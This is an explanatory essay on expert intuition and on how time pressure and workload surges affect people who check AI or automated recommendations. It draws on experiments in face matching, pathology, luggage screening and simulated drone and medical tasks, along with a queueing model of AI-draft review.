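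Navy teams in simulators made mistakes much like those aboard the Vincennes. Morrison and colleagues report that officers sometimes remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or the reverse, and that some kept their initial assessment of a threat no matter what information came in later.

Firefighters can also misread a familiar-looking scene. In 2013, crews in West, Texas, attacked what appeared to be an ordinary building fire at a fertiliser depot, and the ammonium nitrate stored there exploded and killed several of them. Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* that the visible cues indicated a type of fire that crews normally attack.

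### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Researchers long disagreed about whether experience protects people from such mistakes. Klein wrote in 1997 that experienced people do not show the biases that psychologists find in laboratory volunteers. But in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison cite a study that found several of these biases in trained naval air-defence personnel doing their normal work. One was *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

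Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for documenting biases in judgment, to find out where they really disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that whether an intuitive judgment deserves trust depends on two conditions, and not on how sure the expert feels. The cues a person can observe must be reliably related to what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

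A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but good play reliably improves the odds, so players can learn to play well.

Fighting ordinary fires fits both conditions quite well. One officer whom Klein and colleagues interviewed knew that if his hoses were hitting the heart of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. When it did not, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. A commander may get this kind of feedback several times in one night. A ship's captain may track thousands of harmless aircraft and never face a real attack, so he has little chance to learn what one looks like.

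People who check an AI system's recommendations often get too little feedback to learn to recognise its mistakes, even when they are experts. Suppose a reviewer approves or rejects 50 recommendations per shift and 2% of them are wrong, which makes one error per shift. If she hears about only one error in ten, she hears about one every ten shifts, or every 500 recommendations. If the developer then halves the error rate, she hears about one every twenty shifts, so improving the system gives her less practice at recognising its mistakes.

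After some actions, people also can't tell whether the action was necessary. A pilot who obeys a "Climb, climb" alert and lands safely usually never finds out whether the aircraft would otherwise have collided. With software, the speed of feedback varies. A developer who approves faulty AI-written code may learn within minutes that a test has failed, but a security flaw in the same code may stay hidden for a year.

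The environment may not be regular either. When a developer updates a model, new errors may replace the ones reviewers have learned to spot. A language model can also express a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the text itself may offer few useful cues.

A checker who can observe the situation directly can catch the AI's mistakes without relying on its output alone. An experienced nurse who sees a grey, sweating patient can tell that a low urgency rating is wrong without knowing anything about the software. Her intuition comes from seeing many patients and often learning what became of them. A reviewer who sees only the recommendation and a summary cannot use this expertise, so the same person may be a worse checker at a remote screen than at the bedside.

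### What an expert needs from an aid

Many decision aids present a ranked list of options. Klein and colleagues predicted in 1988 that under time pressure, experienced people would either ignore such lists or do worse with them. An expert who has recognised the situation already has an action in mind and loses time reading and comparing alternatives. If the expert has misread the situation, a list based on the same misreading will not help. The researchers expected more benefit from aids that help people understand the situation.

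Kern and colleagues argue that this explains why incident commanders still make little use of digital aids. Many of these aids supply large amounts of data and are designed for commanders who will analyse it step by step. They base this explanation on earlier research and accident reports, and their project is running simulator experiments to study how commanders decide.

The Navy built a prototype aid around recognition. It put an arrow next to each aircraft's altitude to show whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending, which officers using the existing equipment had to work out for themselves. A panel showed the system's assessment of whether an aircraft was a threat, the evidence for and against that assessment, and the assumptions a person would have to make to accept it. For example, a commander might have to assume that an aircraft was armed to regard it as a threat, and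 could send a friendly aircraft to check.

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the prototype with eight expert teams. Each team worked through two simulated scenarios with their normal displays and two with the prototype added. At set moments, the researchers asked which contacts (aircraft or vessels) mattered most and compared the answers with those of five specialists. With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through the scenarios, and were more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. The prototype made no difference to how often they warned contacts or targeted them with radar, which can provoke the other side.

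These results support only the display as a whole, because the researchers could not measure each panel's effect separately. Officers said the panel of evidence for and against was valuable when the data conflicted and they had time to read it, but they spent more time on the quick summaries. They disliked a panel that compared each contact with the typical features of known threats, and the designers dropped it. That panel imitated the officers' own thinking more closely than any other, so copying how experts think evidently doesn't guarantee a useful aid.

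An expert with only seconds to decide is probably helped most by the one fact that contradicts their first judgment, shown where they are already looking. For the crew of the Vincennes, that fact was the aircraft's climb. They might not have read a long list of counterarguments.

The case against lists of options is weaker when experts run out of ideas of their own. The commander at the highway sign rejected two standard methods and never thought of using a rope. A short list of rescue equipment might have suggested it. The crews at the pumping station had no familiar type of incident to match, so they needed help finding and comparing options. Klein accepts that comparing options makes sense for novices, people with plenty of time, and anyone who has to find the best option or justify the choice to others. An aid may therefore need to show veterans and beginners different things.

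### Losing expertise through hurried use of AI

People gain the expertise to recognize situations by handling cases themselves, so an aid that takes over this work may weaken the expertise of the people who are supposed to check it. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) describes a model of this process that Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues published in the *Academy of Management Review*. The model concerns managers who use generative AI such as ChatGPT.

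In the model, a manager under intense time pressure asks the AI for an answer instead of working through the problem. The manager finishes sooner but has not questioned the people involved, sought other views or seen the situation firsthand. If this happens often enough, the manager gradually loses the ability to do these things well. Lindebaum and colleagues call this *epistemic de-skilling*, a loss of the skills people use to acquire knowledge.

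They also describe an opposite process, *epistemic up-skilling*, which they expect when managers know they will have to justify their decisions. These managers have a reason to test the AI's answer and, if the AI cannot explain it, must work out the reasons themselves. However, this takes time, and many jobs combine accountability with time pressure.

Nobody has yet tested this theoretical model directly. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, cites related evidence from a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions of using generative AI at work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. The data are self-reported, and the survey cannot show whether trusting the AI made workers think less. They may have trusted it most with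 tasks that needed little thought.

By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, some of the judgment that managers could lose through relying on AI may never have been very reliable, because they often wait months to see the result of a decision and many other things influence that result. The potential loss is greater in work with quick, clear feedback, such as reading an X-ray and then learning what the surgeon found. To measure this loss, researchers would have to follow people for months and sometimes take the AI away, because a good decision made with its help does not show how well the person would have decided alone.

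## What time pressure does to the checking of a machine's advice

A hurried person working alone has to judge on less evidence or miss the deadline. With a decision aid, they can instead accept its recommendation and stop looking for evidence. Experimenters study this by giving people a task and an aid that is sometimes wrong, varying the time allowed per case, and counting how often people's final answers match the aid's.

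That count measures *reliance*, which is how much people follow advice, whether or not it is right. Greater reliance helps when the aid is right and hurts when it is wrong, so it does not by itself show that people are checking less well. Experimenters need many cases where the aid is wrong to test that, and a realistically accurate aid is rarely wrong.

### More reliance when time is short

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission with help from an automated aid. They varied the time available and the aid's reliability. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved the joint performance of person and machine when the aid was highly reliable. With an unreliable aid, joint performance suffered under time pressure.

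*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes a related experiment by Rice and Keller. People who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and scored lower than the aid would have alone, while hurried people tended to comply and matched or beat it. The paper's own experiment varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when they were easy, because people who can spot a target at a glance have little to gain from advice.

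Rice and colleagues suggest that their result could lead to a way to make people less likely to reject good advice. Hurrying people on purpose would work only if the organisation already knew that the aid was reliable on the cases at hand, and then it could let the aid decide instead.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used a task closer to a real job, comparing a traveller's face with a passport photograph. They showed 129 American adults 78 pairs of face photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and then gave a final answer, with no time limit on answering. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

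| Viewing time | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Pairs on which people changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

Cutting the viewing time from 10 seconds to 2 lowered people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points when they worked alone, but by only about 2 points once they had seen the system's answer. (The figures in the "before advice" column are derived from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.)

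People changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces only briefly. Hurried people are wrong more often, so they disagree with an accurate system more often and have more answers to change. Between the 10-second and 2-second conditions, wrong first answers became about 15% more common and changes of answer about 20% more common. Extra disagreement could therefore account for most of the increase, even if people were no more willing to defer to the system.

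Professionals also rely on an aid more when hurried, though the difference is small. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, recruited 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate beside each image. In both rounds, half the images had a 10-second countdown.

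Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as the size of the change in an expert's estimate divided by the initial gap between that estimate and the AI's. If an expert first said 20%, the AI said 40% and the expert then said 30%, reliance was 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. This measure ignores direction, so an expert who moved away from the AI's estimate would also get a positive score, and erratic answers under pressure would push the average up. But in a second analysis, which accounts for direction, the AI's estimate also had more weight in experts' answers under the countdown (0.48, compared with 0.41 without it).

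### Accepting the aid's mistakes

In the face-matching experiment, the system was wrong about two of the 26 pairs at each viewing time, and its wrong answers led many people to abandon a correct one. On these pairs, people's share of correct answers fell by 44% of its starting value at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. The larger drops at the shorter times may reflect more overreliance under pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Hua and colleagues point out that two wrong answers per person at each viewing time are too few to settle the question.

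Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of genetic test needs. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been correct without the AI switched to the wrong side after seeing its incorrect estimate. In another 29, correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. Of the 38 harmful changes, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make them more frequent.

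The mistakes did get larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points in the 19 hurried cases and 19.4 in the unhurried ones. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with so few cases and such widely scattered errors, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The AI also may not have caused all 38 changes, because a pathologist who judges the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give estimates on different sides of 25% with no AI involved.

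Tatasciore and Loft had people decide which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice (*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*). Participants detected fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25, as Salatino, Prével and colleagues report (*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, 2025).

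This effect is clearer than the one in the face-matching experiment, perhaps because the deadline here cut into the time for examining the advice. In the face-matching experiment, the photographs were gone by the time the advice appeared, so participants could weigh it against their memory and their confidence but could not look again. Hua and colleagues therefore hurried people's first judgment but not their checking of the advice.

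### What hurried people leave unexamined

Few experimenters have measured checking directly. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) did so in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. Their 45 participants, all beginners, searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. After a brief glimpse of the whole image, they could see only a small window of it at a time, which they moved with the mouse. This let the researchers record how much of each bag each participant inspected. For half of the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated beforehand whether the bag was dangerous.

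When a bag contained no weapon, hurried people inspected less of it before declaring it safe. People with the aid also stopped searching sooner than people without it. Accuracy fell from 90.4% with 10 seconds to 83.7% with 5, mostly because hurried people missed more weapons.

When there was a weapon, hurried people inspected about as much of the image as unhurried people did, only faster. The difference is probably because a person can stop searching once they see a gun, but has to look through the whole bag to be sure there isn't one. Time pressure should therefore impair the checking of an aid's all-clears more than the checking of its alarms. For a triage nurse, an all-clear would be a recommendation that the patient can wait.

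Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, similarly found that people examined less of a simulated medical image when they were under time pressure, and also when they had an aid. The aid reduced the loss of accuracy caused by time pressure, but person and aid together still did worse than the aid alone.

### Advice before or after one's own judgment

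An aid can give its recommendation before or after the person has formed a view. Advice that comes first saves time, but it may also act as an *anchor*, a starting point from which people adjust too little. If they adjust gradually, a deadline will leave them closer to the anchor. This seems to have happened in an experiment, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, on predicting students' performance with AI. People with less time moved less far from the AI's prediction.

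The same two Berlin researchers had earlier tested both orders in luggage screening, giving people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. They tested each order in a separate experiment. In the one where advice came first, time pressure reduced performance with or without an aid, and Salatino and colleagues note that people also agreed with many incorrect recommendations. In the one where advice came after people had inspected the image, time pressure reduced performance only for those without an aid, a result that Hua and colleagues compare with their own. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the different results.

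*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders in one experiment. Its 316 participants played doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, they had to work out from a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules which medicine used the most symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Since the inferior medicine earned half a point, the AI alone would have averaged 0.70 points per alien.

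Everyone worked for 20 minutes. Half of them saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien. Nothing happened when the second clock ran out except that it turned red and went on into negative numbers, so this was a nudge more than a deadline. It still made people much faster:

| | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks | Seconds per alien, no clocks | Seconds per alien, clocks | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks |
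|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Advice after own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Overreliance here is the share of the AI's imperfect recommendations that people chose. When the advice came first, time pressure raised overreliance from 41% to 59%, the clearest sign in any of these experiments that hurried people accept more bad advice. When people answered before seeing the advice, they accepted fewer imperfect recommendations but took 14 seconds longer per alien.

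Whether advice should come first or afterwards depends on how serious a mistake is. In 20 minutes, a hurried person who gets advice first treats about 29 aliens and scores roughly 22 points, while one who gets it afterwards treats about 22 and scores roughly 17. But the person who gets advice first also adopts about 7 imperfect recommendations, compared with about 4 for the other. Advice first is better if a wrong medicine only fails to earn a point, but advice afterwards could easily be worth the extra time if a wrong medicine kills the patient.

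The overreliance figures also overstate how careless people were. Half of the AI's imperfect recommendations were medicines that would have worked, and the explanation supplied with the advice made this easy to confirm. A hurried doctor who confirms that a medicine works but does not look for a better one is still checking the advice, though less thoroughly.

Giving advice after a first answer also creates two points at which time can run short. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time available at each point separately. Giving people less time to study the problem before answering had different effects in different tasks, and did not consistently make them rely more on the AI. They usually relied on it less when they had less time to make the final decision after seeing the advice.

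Time pressure can also lower reliance. People mostly stuck to their first answers, and it takes time to read a contrary recommendation and change one's mind. A person who runs out of time at that stage keeps the original answer, right or wrong. Hua and colleagues hurried only the first look and set no time limit on the final decision, the combination most likely to raise reliance. A display that holds back its advice until the last few seconds to get an independent human opinion may therefore leave the person no time to use the advice.

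### Habits that outlast the deadline

Before the 20-minute experiment, Swaroop and colleagues tested 159 people in four five-minute blocks, with clocks present in every other block. The clocks did not significantly raise overreliance, even when the advice came first. This seems to be because people did not slow down again when the clocks were removed. Those who began without clocks worked at a leisurely pace, sped up when the clocks appeared, and then kept much the same pace and habits.

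When each person in an experiment works both with and without a deadline, habits from the hurried part can carry over into the unhurried part, which makes the comparison understate the deadline's effect. Hua and colleagues used this design and varied the order of the viewing times so that no condition always came first.

In *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2010), 72 students searched for targets with an aid that was right 95% of the time. They did this in two sessions, with or without time pressure in each. Students who had been hurried in the first session kept complying with the aid in the second, even when they had time to overrule it, and performed just as well.

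This habit is useful with an aid that is right 95% of the time, but with one like the alien doctors' AI, which gave imperfect advice in four cases out of ten, it wastes time people could have spent improving on the advice. The carry-over might be harder to notice in a workplace, since a nurse who learns to click through recommendations on a busy day may still do so days later when it is quiet. Both experiments were too short to show whether the habit fades.

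### Four seconds to decide on an attack

Salatino and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers of the Royal Military Academy in Brussels act as drone operators and decide, in each scenario, whether to attack a group of enemies. Some scenarios were easy because only enemies were at risk or because an attack would gain too little. Others were moral dilemmas in which an attack could harm civilians and holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half of the trials and 4 seconds in the rest. In some trials, an AI recommendation appeared after they had read the scenario.

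The researchers expected time pressure to make people rely too much on the AI and therefore decide differently. The only effect on decisions they report is that of scenario type. Participants attacked in 96% of the clear cases for attack, 2% of the clear cases against, and 60% of the dilemmas. The researchers do not report how often people followed the AI or what happened when it was wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence about reliance in either direction.

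People's sense of responsibility did change. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating was 69 with the AI and 75 without it, and 71 with a 4-second limit compared with 73 with 15 seconds. In the dilemmas, it fell from 74 to 70 under the shorter limit. Salatino and colleagues take the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that it may lead to overreliance. But the ratings behind that effect come from trials both with and without an AI, and people may feel less responsible for a four-second decision simply because they had too little time to decide properly. The differences are also only a few points on a 200-point scale. They would matter in practice if people who feel less responsible go on to check the advice less, which the experiment did not test.

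### Why people fall short of an accurate aid

In the face-matching experiment, people who received the system's advice were right about 79% of the time, while the system alone was right 92% of the time. They knew how accurate the system was and could have gained 13 percentage points by copying its answer every time.

Overreliance on the system can't explain most of the errors. The 129 participants gave 10,062 final answers, of which about 2,120 were wrong. The system was wrong in only 774 of the 10,062 cases. Even if people had copied all its mistakes, about 1,350 of their errors, or nearly two-thirds, would still have come on pairs where the system was right.

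People rejected good advice because they overestimated their own judgment. When they said their first answer was "definitely" right, it was right 74% of the time, so the system was more accurate even then. Yet they switched to the system's answer on only 7% of the pairs after a "definite" first answer, compared with 30% after a guess.

People were also poor at telling good advice from bad. Those who had guessed switched to the system's answer on 30% of the pairs it got right and 33% of the pairs it got wrong. Those who were "definitely" sure switched on 6.7% of each. These are shares of all pairs, including those where person and system already agreed, so the comparison is rough. But people's confidence clearly affected whether they switched far more than the system's correctness did.

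People can also lose accuracy by following an aid inconsistently. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in a choice between two answers, and a person with no way to spot its mistakes overrules it in a random 5% of cases, reasoning that it must be wrong sometimes. The person will be right 95% × 95% + 5% × 5% = 90.5% of the time, compared with 95% if they always followed the aid. A hurried person has less time to second-guess the aid, which may be why pressure improved results in the drone experiments. A later paper on time pressure gives this explanation in its title, *Time pressure heuristics can improve performance due to increased consistency* (2012). The effect can also occur without an aid. In one comparison in *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), hurried people predicted the more likely outcome more often and did better as a result.

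People can beat the aid when the task gives them something to check. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into two equal groups by how often they accepted imperfect advice. Only the group that accepted less of it scored higher than both the AI alone and the people without AI, with and without time pressure. This result would prove little on its own, because the groups were defined by their mistakes, so the researchers also sorted people by the first half of the session and compared their scores in the second. The difference mostly remained.

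The alien doctors could check a recommendation they doubted against all the rules and symptoms in front of them, while people who doubted the face-recognition system had only their memory of two faces. When people have no such way to check a very accurate aid's answers, asking them to approve those answers will often make the results worse, with or without a deadline.

### Bias or good sense

The extra reliance that remains may be automation bias, which stress makes worse. It may instead be sensible, because haste impairs people's own judgment but not the aid's.

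Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person is right with probability h, the aid is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the aid is:

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

When an aid and a person disagree, the aid's chance of being right is more than one-half whenever its accuracy, a, is greater than the person's, h. A person who cannot investigate further should therefore side with whichever of the two is usually more accurate. If the aid is right 70% of the time and the person is right 80% of the time when unhurried, the aid has a 37% chance of being right in a disagreement, so the person should overrule it. If haste reduces the person's accuracy to 60%, the aid's chance rises to 61%, and the person should defer.

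The face-matching results fit fairly well with the view that it is sensible to defer more to a machine under time pressure. The system was more accurate than the participants at every viewing time, so they should have deferred to it throughout, and they came slightly closer to doing so under time pressure.

When two independent estimates are both right on average, the best mixture weights each by its precision, so the aid's share should be the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of both variances. The pathologists' results fit this rule surprisingly closely. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. If a weight of 0.48 on the AI was right for unhurried experts, the larger error would justify about 0.54 for hurried ones, which is the average that Rosbach and colleagues measured. Some of this agreement must be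 luck, because the calculation uses average error in place of the standard deviation and assumes the AI's errors are unrelated to the experts'. But the experts' shift towards the AI was not obviously too large.

Rieger and colleagues studied luggage screening with an aid that was right 85% of the time, which is not clearly better than people do alone. They found no sign that hurried people depended on it more. They call this "sort of functional", since people screened slightly better without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%). If time pressure generally made people defer to machines, it should have done so here too.

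This result is only mixed evidence of good sense, however. Percentages of correct answers reflect both how well someone can tell dangerous bags from safe ones and how readily they raise the alarm. On a measure of the first alone, the aid scored 2.59, unhurried people 2.81 and hurried people 1.96. By that measure, the aid outperformed people once they had to hurry, so they should have relied on it more. Rieger and colleagues also note that earlier experiments that did find greater dependence put people under much more severe time pressure.

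If people rely on an aid because checking it isn't always worth the effort, they should check more when mistakes matter more. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* describes an experiment in which people used an unreliable aid to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions, and could check its advice with a calculator for a small penalty. When more money was at stake, they checked more often and rejected more of the incorrect advice. But when the aid showed more about how it had reached its recommendation, they checked less, and their decisions were no more accurate. They seem to have treated an explanation as a partial substitute for a check, which fits the bias reading better.

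The effect of the order of advice also suggests that people's reliance on the AI was not entirely sensible. The AI was equally accurate whether it advised the alien doctors first or afterwards, so people who simply compared its accuracy with their own should have accepted the same share of its imperfect advice in both cases. Under time pressure, they accepted 59% when it came first and 44% when it came afterwards. Some of the difference may have been a reasonable way to save time, since people finished sooner with advice first and scored almost as many points. It is harder to justify their keeping hurried habits once they no longer had a reason to save time.

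When the aid is good, people's extra reliance on it under time pressure therefore looks mostly reasonable on average. People are much worse at adjusting that reliance from case to case, and at reducing it when the aid is poor or the time pressure ends. Calling all of the extra reliance bias would wrongly suggest that hurried people should trust themselves more, which would have made them less accurate in the face-matching task.

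A trial registered in August 2026 may add to this evidence. In *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) planned to have 400 people count objects in pictures, with an AI whose recommendations are right two-thirds of the time. A correct answer earns 25 cents, and a wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents depending on the group. Always following the AI would therefore earn an average of about 12.5, 8 or 4 cents per picture. The researchers also planned to ask people how accurate they think they and the AI are, and how much they would pay to use it. These answers could be compared directly with how much people rely on the AI, which most of the earlier experiments don't allow. The registry entry, last updated in September 2026, contains no results. Everyone has the same time limit, so the trial can show how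 hurried people respond to larger penalties for mistakes, but not how they would have behaved with more time.

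## What a surge of cases does to the people who check them

Most experiments on hurried checking limit how long a person can spend on one case. In a surge nobody sets such a limit, but each extra minute spent on a case makes other people wait longer. How much longer depends mainly on how busy the checker already is.

### Why queues form before a team is full

*Utilisation* is the share of a team's capacity that arriving work takes up. A triage nurse who needs four minutes per patient can see 15 an hour, so 12 arrivals an hour bring her to 80%. Some patients still have to wait, even though she is free for 12 minutes an hour, because they arrive irregularly. If nobody comes for ten minutes, she cannot save those minutes for when three people walk in together.

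For cases that arrive at random and that one server handles in turn, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per case

Here ρ is the utilisation, and c² measures how much the time per case varies (its variance divided by the square of its average). If every case takes the same time, c² is 0. Suppose it is 1, as when most patients take less than four minutes and a few take much longer. The middle factor is then 1, and the nurse's patients wait as follows:

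| Utilisation | Arrivals per hour | ρ/(1 − ρ) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 1 | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 12 | 4 | 16 minutes |
| 95% | 14.25 | 19 | 76 minutes |

Raising the load from 80% to 95% of capacity adds only about two patients an hour, but the wait grows almost fivefold because the spare capacity for clearing each backlog shrinks from 20% to 5%.

Time spent checking lengthens waits just as extra arrivals do. If the nurse who is busy 80% of the time spends 30 seconds more per patient checking the aid's recommendation, she becomes busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises from 16 minutes to about 40. If she were busy 50% of the time to begin with, the same 30 seconds would add less than two minutes to the wait.

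Above 100%, the queue simply grows for as long as the surge lasts. With 20 arrivals an hour, five more people are waiting at the end of each hour than at the start. After two hours there are ten, and when arrivals fall back to 12 an hour the nurse can reduce the queue by only three an hour, so the delays outlast the surge by more than three hours. (The formula itself gives a long-run average. A busy half-hour at 95% would not produce waits of 76 minutes, while arrivals that come in clusters would make the waits in the table longer.)

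### A model of checking in a queue

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply this formula to a team that either handles cases by hand or checks an AI's drafts. A draft could be a recommendation, a reply to a customer or a piece of code. Producing it costs the team almost no time, but a reviewer then spends r hours on it. The chance that it still contains an error afterwards is:

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · exp(−κr)

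The chance of an error is p₀ without review, p∞ is the part of that chance that no amount of review would remove, and κ is the reviewer's skill. If κ is 2 per hour and p∞ is zero, every 21 minutes of review halves the remaining chance of an error, so the first minutes remove the most.

Errors that the reviewer misses come back as *rework*, such as corrections, complaints and repairs. If the reviewer spends r hours on each case, a share p(r) of cases come back, and each of those takes an average of μ hours to fix, then an AI-assisted case takes an average of r + p(r)μ hours of human time. In one of the paper's examples, a case takes an hour by hand. With the AI, the reviewer spends half an hour on each draft, and 15% of cases come back and need about 2 hours 20 minutes more. The average case then takes 0.85 hours, 15% less than by hand.

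The time per case also becomes much less predictable, because most cases take half an hour and a few take several hours. In the formula, c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. When one case arrives every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes if the team works by hand and 42 minutes with the AI, even though the AI saves time on the average case. When nine cases arrive every ten hours, the wait is about five hours by hand and three with the AI. The AI therefore looks most useful in a surge, as long as reviewers keep spending half an hour on each draft. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that they would be rational to spend less.

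### Why a busy reviewer should check less

Suppose the reviewer can tell from a quick look at the case and the draft that it has a probability π of containing an error. An error that escapes does harm K. An hour of review also does harm, because other cases wait longer, and θ is the price of that hour. The reviewer should choose the review time r that makes the total as small as possible:

θr + Kπ · exp(−κr)

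At the start of a review, the expected harm falls at a rate of κKπ per hour, while the cost of waiting rises at a rate of θ. Starting is therefore worthwhile only if κKπ is greater than θ, or:

π > θ/(κK)

Drafts below a certain risk threshold go through unchecked. The reviewer checks riskier drafts until the remaining risk falls to that threshold, then stops because another minute of checking would reduce the risk too little to justify the time.

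The queue determines θ, the weight given to review time, so nobody has to set it. The nurse's extra 30 seconds added little delay at 50% utilisation and much more at 80%. Review time also affects the queue, so Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the value of θ that is consistent with the queue it produces.

In their main example, three cases arrive every four hours, κ is 2 and K is 2. They compare an ordinary mix of drafts with one in which risky drafts are more common:

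| | Ordinary mix | Riskier mix |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an hour of review, θ | 0.426 | 1.316 |
| Threshold, θ/(κK) | 0.106 | 0.329 |
| Utilisation | 50% | 62% |
| Average wait | 45 minutes | 106 minutes |

A draft with a 20% chance of error gets a 19-minute check in the ordinary mix and no check in the riskier one. For a draft with a 60% chance of error, the check shrinks from 52 minutes to 18. This happens even when no more cases arrive, because riskier drafts take longer to check and come back more often. A surge that also brought more cases would normally raise the threshold for checking a draft further.

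Fewer drafts can skip review even when the threshold rises. The risk curves in the example imply that about 25% of drafts fall below the threshold in the ordinary mix but only 10% in the riskier one, which contains few safe drafts. Most of the damage comes from shorter checks on the rest. The average review falls from about 32 minutes to 21, and the share of reviewed drafts that still contain an error rises from about 9% to 32%. The same curves imply that the AI gets 40% of drafts wrong in the ordinary mix and 69% in the riskier one, which few organisations would accept. The effects of a surge would be milder with a better AI.

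The threshold also rises this steeply only because K stays at 2. Bartolucci and Vivo allow K to include the time needed to correct an error, but the price of that time also rises when the queue is busy. Rework averages 1.5 hours in the example, which comes to 0.64 at the lower price and 1.97 at the higher one. If K rose by the difference, to about 3.3, the threshold at the higher price would be about 0.20 instead of 0.33. Skipping checks during a surge therefore makes most sense if the missed errors can be corrected in a quieter week, or if they harm only people outside the team. In the second case, it makes sense only for the team, unless K includes the outsiders' losses.

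### When AI can rescue an overloaded team

An AI can relieve a team that has more work than it can handle only if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand:

r + p(r)μ < time by hand

This condition does not include how quickly the AI produces a draft. Suppose 11 cases arrive every ten hours and each takes an hour by hand, so the queue grows without limit. The AI from the first example cuts the time to 0.85 hours per case, so the team can keep up if it uses the AI for at least 61% of cases. If each missed error took four hours to fix instead of 2 hours 20 minutes, AI-assisted cases would average 1.1 hours, and using the AI would make the overload worse.

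A team can also appear to meet the condition by leaving its errors for customers or next year's staff to deal with, because the rework then never appears in the team's records. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore recommend following cases after they leave the team, which takes a long time when serious errors are rare.

### What the model assumes

The model treats all reviewers as one pool of attention, although in many organisations a few senior people are the bottleneck. It assumes that cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, that the AI's quality does not change, and that longer review makes a missed error less likely but no less serious. If reviewers catch the worst errors first, as they well might, the model overstates the rework. It also leaves out anyone who tries to exploit the threshold, such as a fraudster who learns which claims get little scrutiny and makes his own look like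 them.

The most doubtful assumption is probably that reviewers can judge a draft's risk correctly at a glance. The people in the face-matching experiment could hardly tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, and a threshold is of little use to a reviewer in that position. Bartolucci and Vivo also used illustrative numbers rather than fitting them to a real workplace.

### How hospital staff respond to load

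The reviewers in the model also work equally well all day, however long the queue. Kc and Terwiesch (2009) tested this kind of assumption in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, using a large American teaching hospital's records of 17,000 trips by porters moving patients and of 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients.

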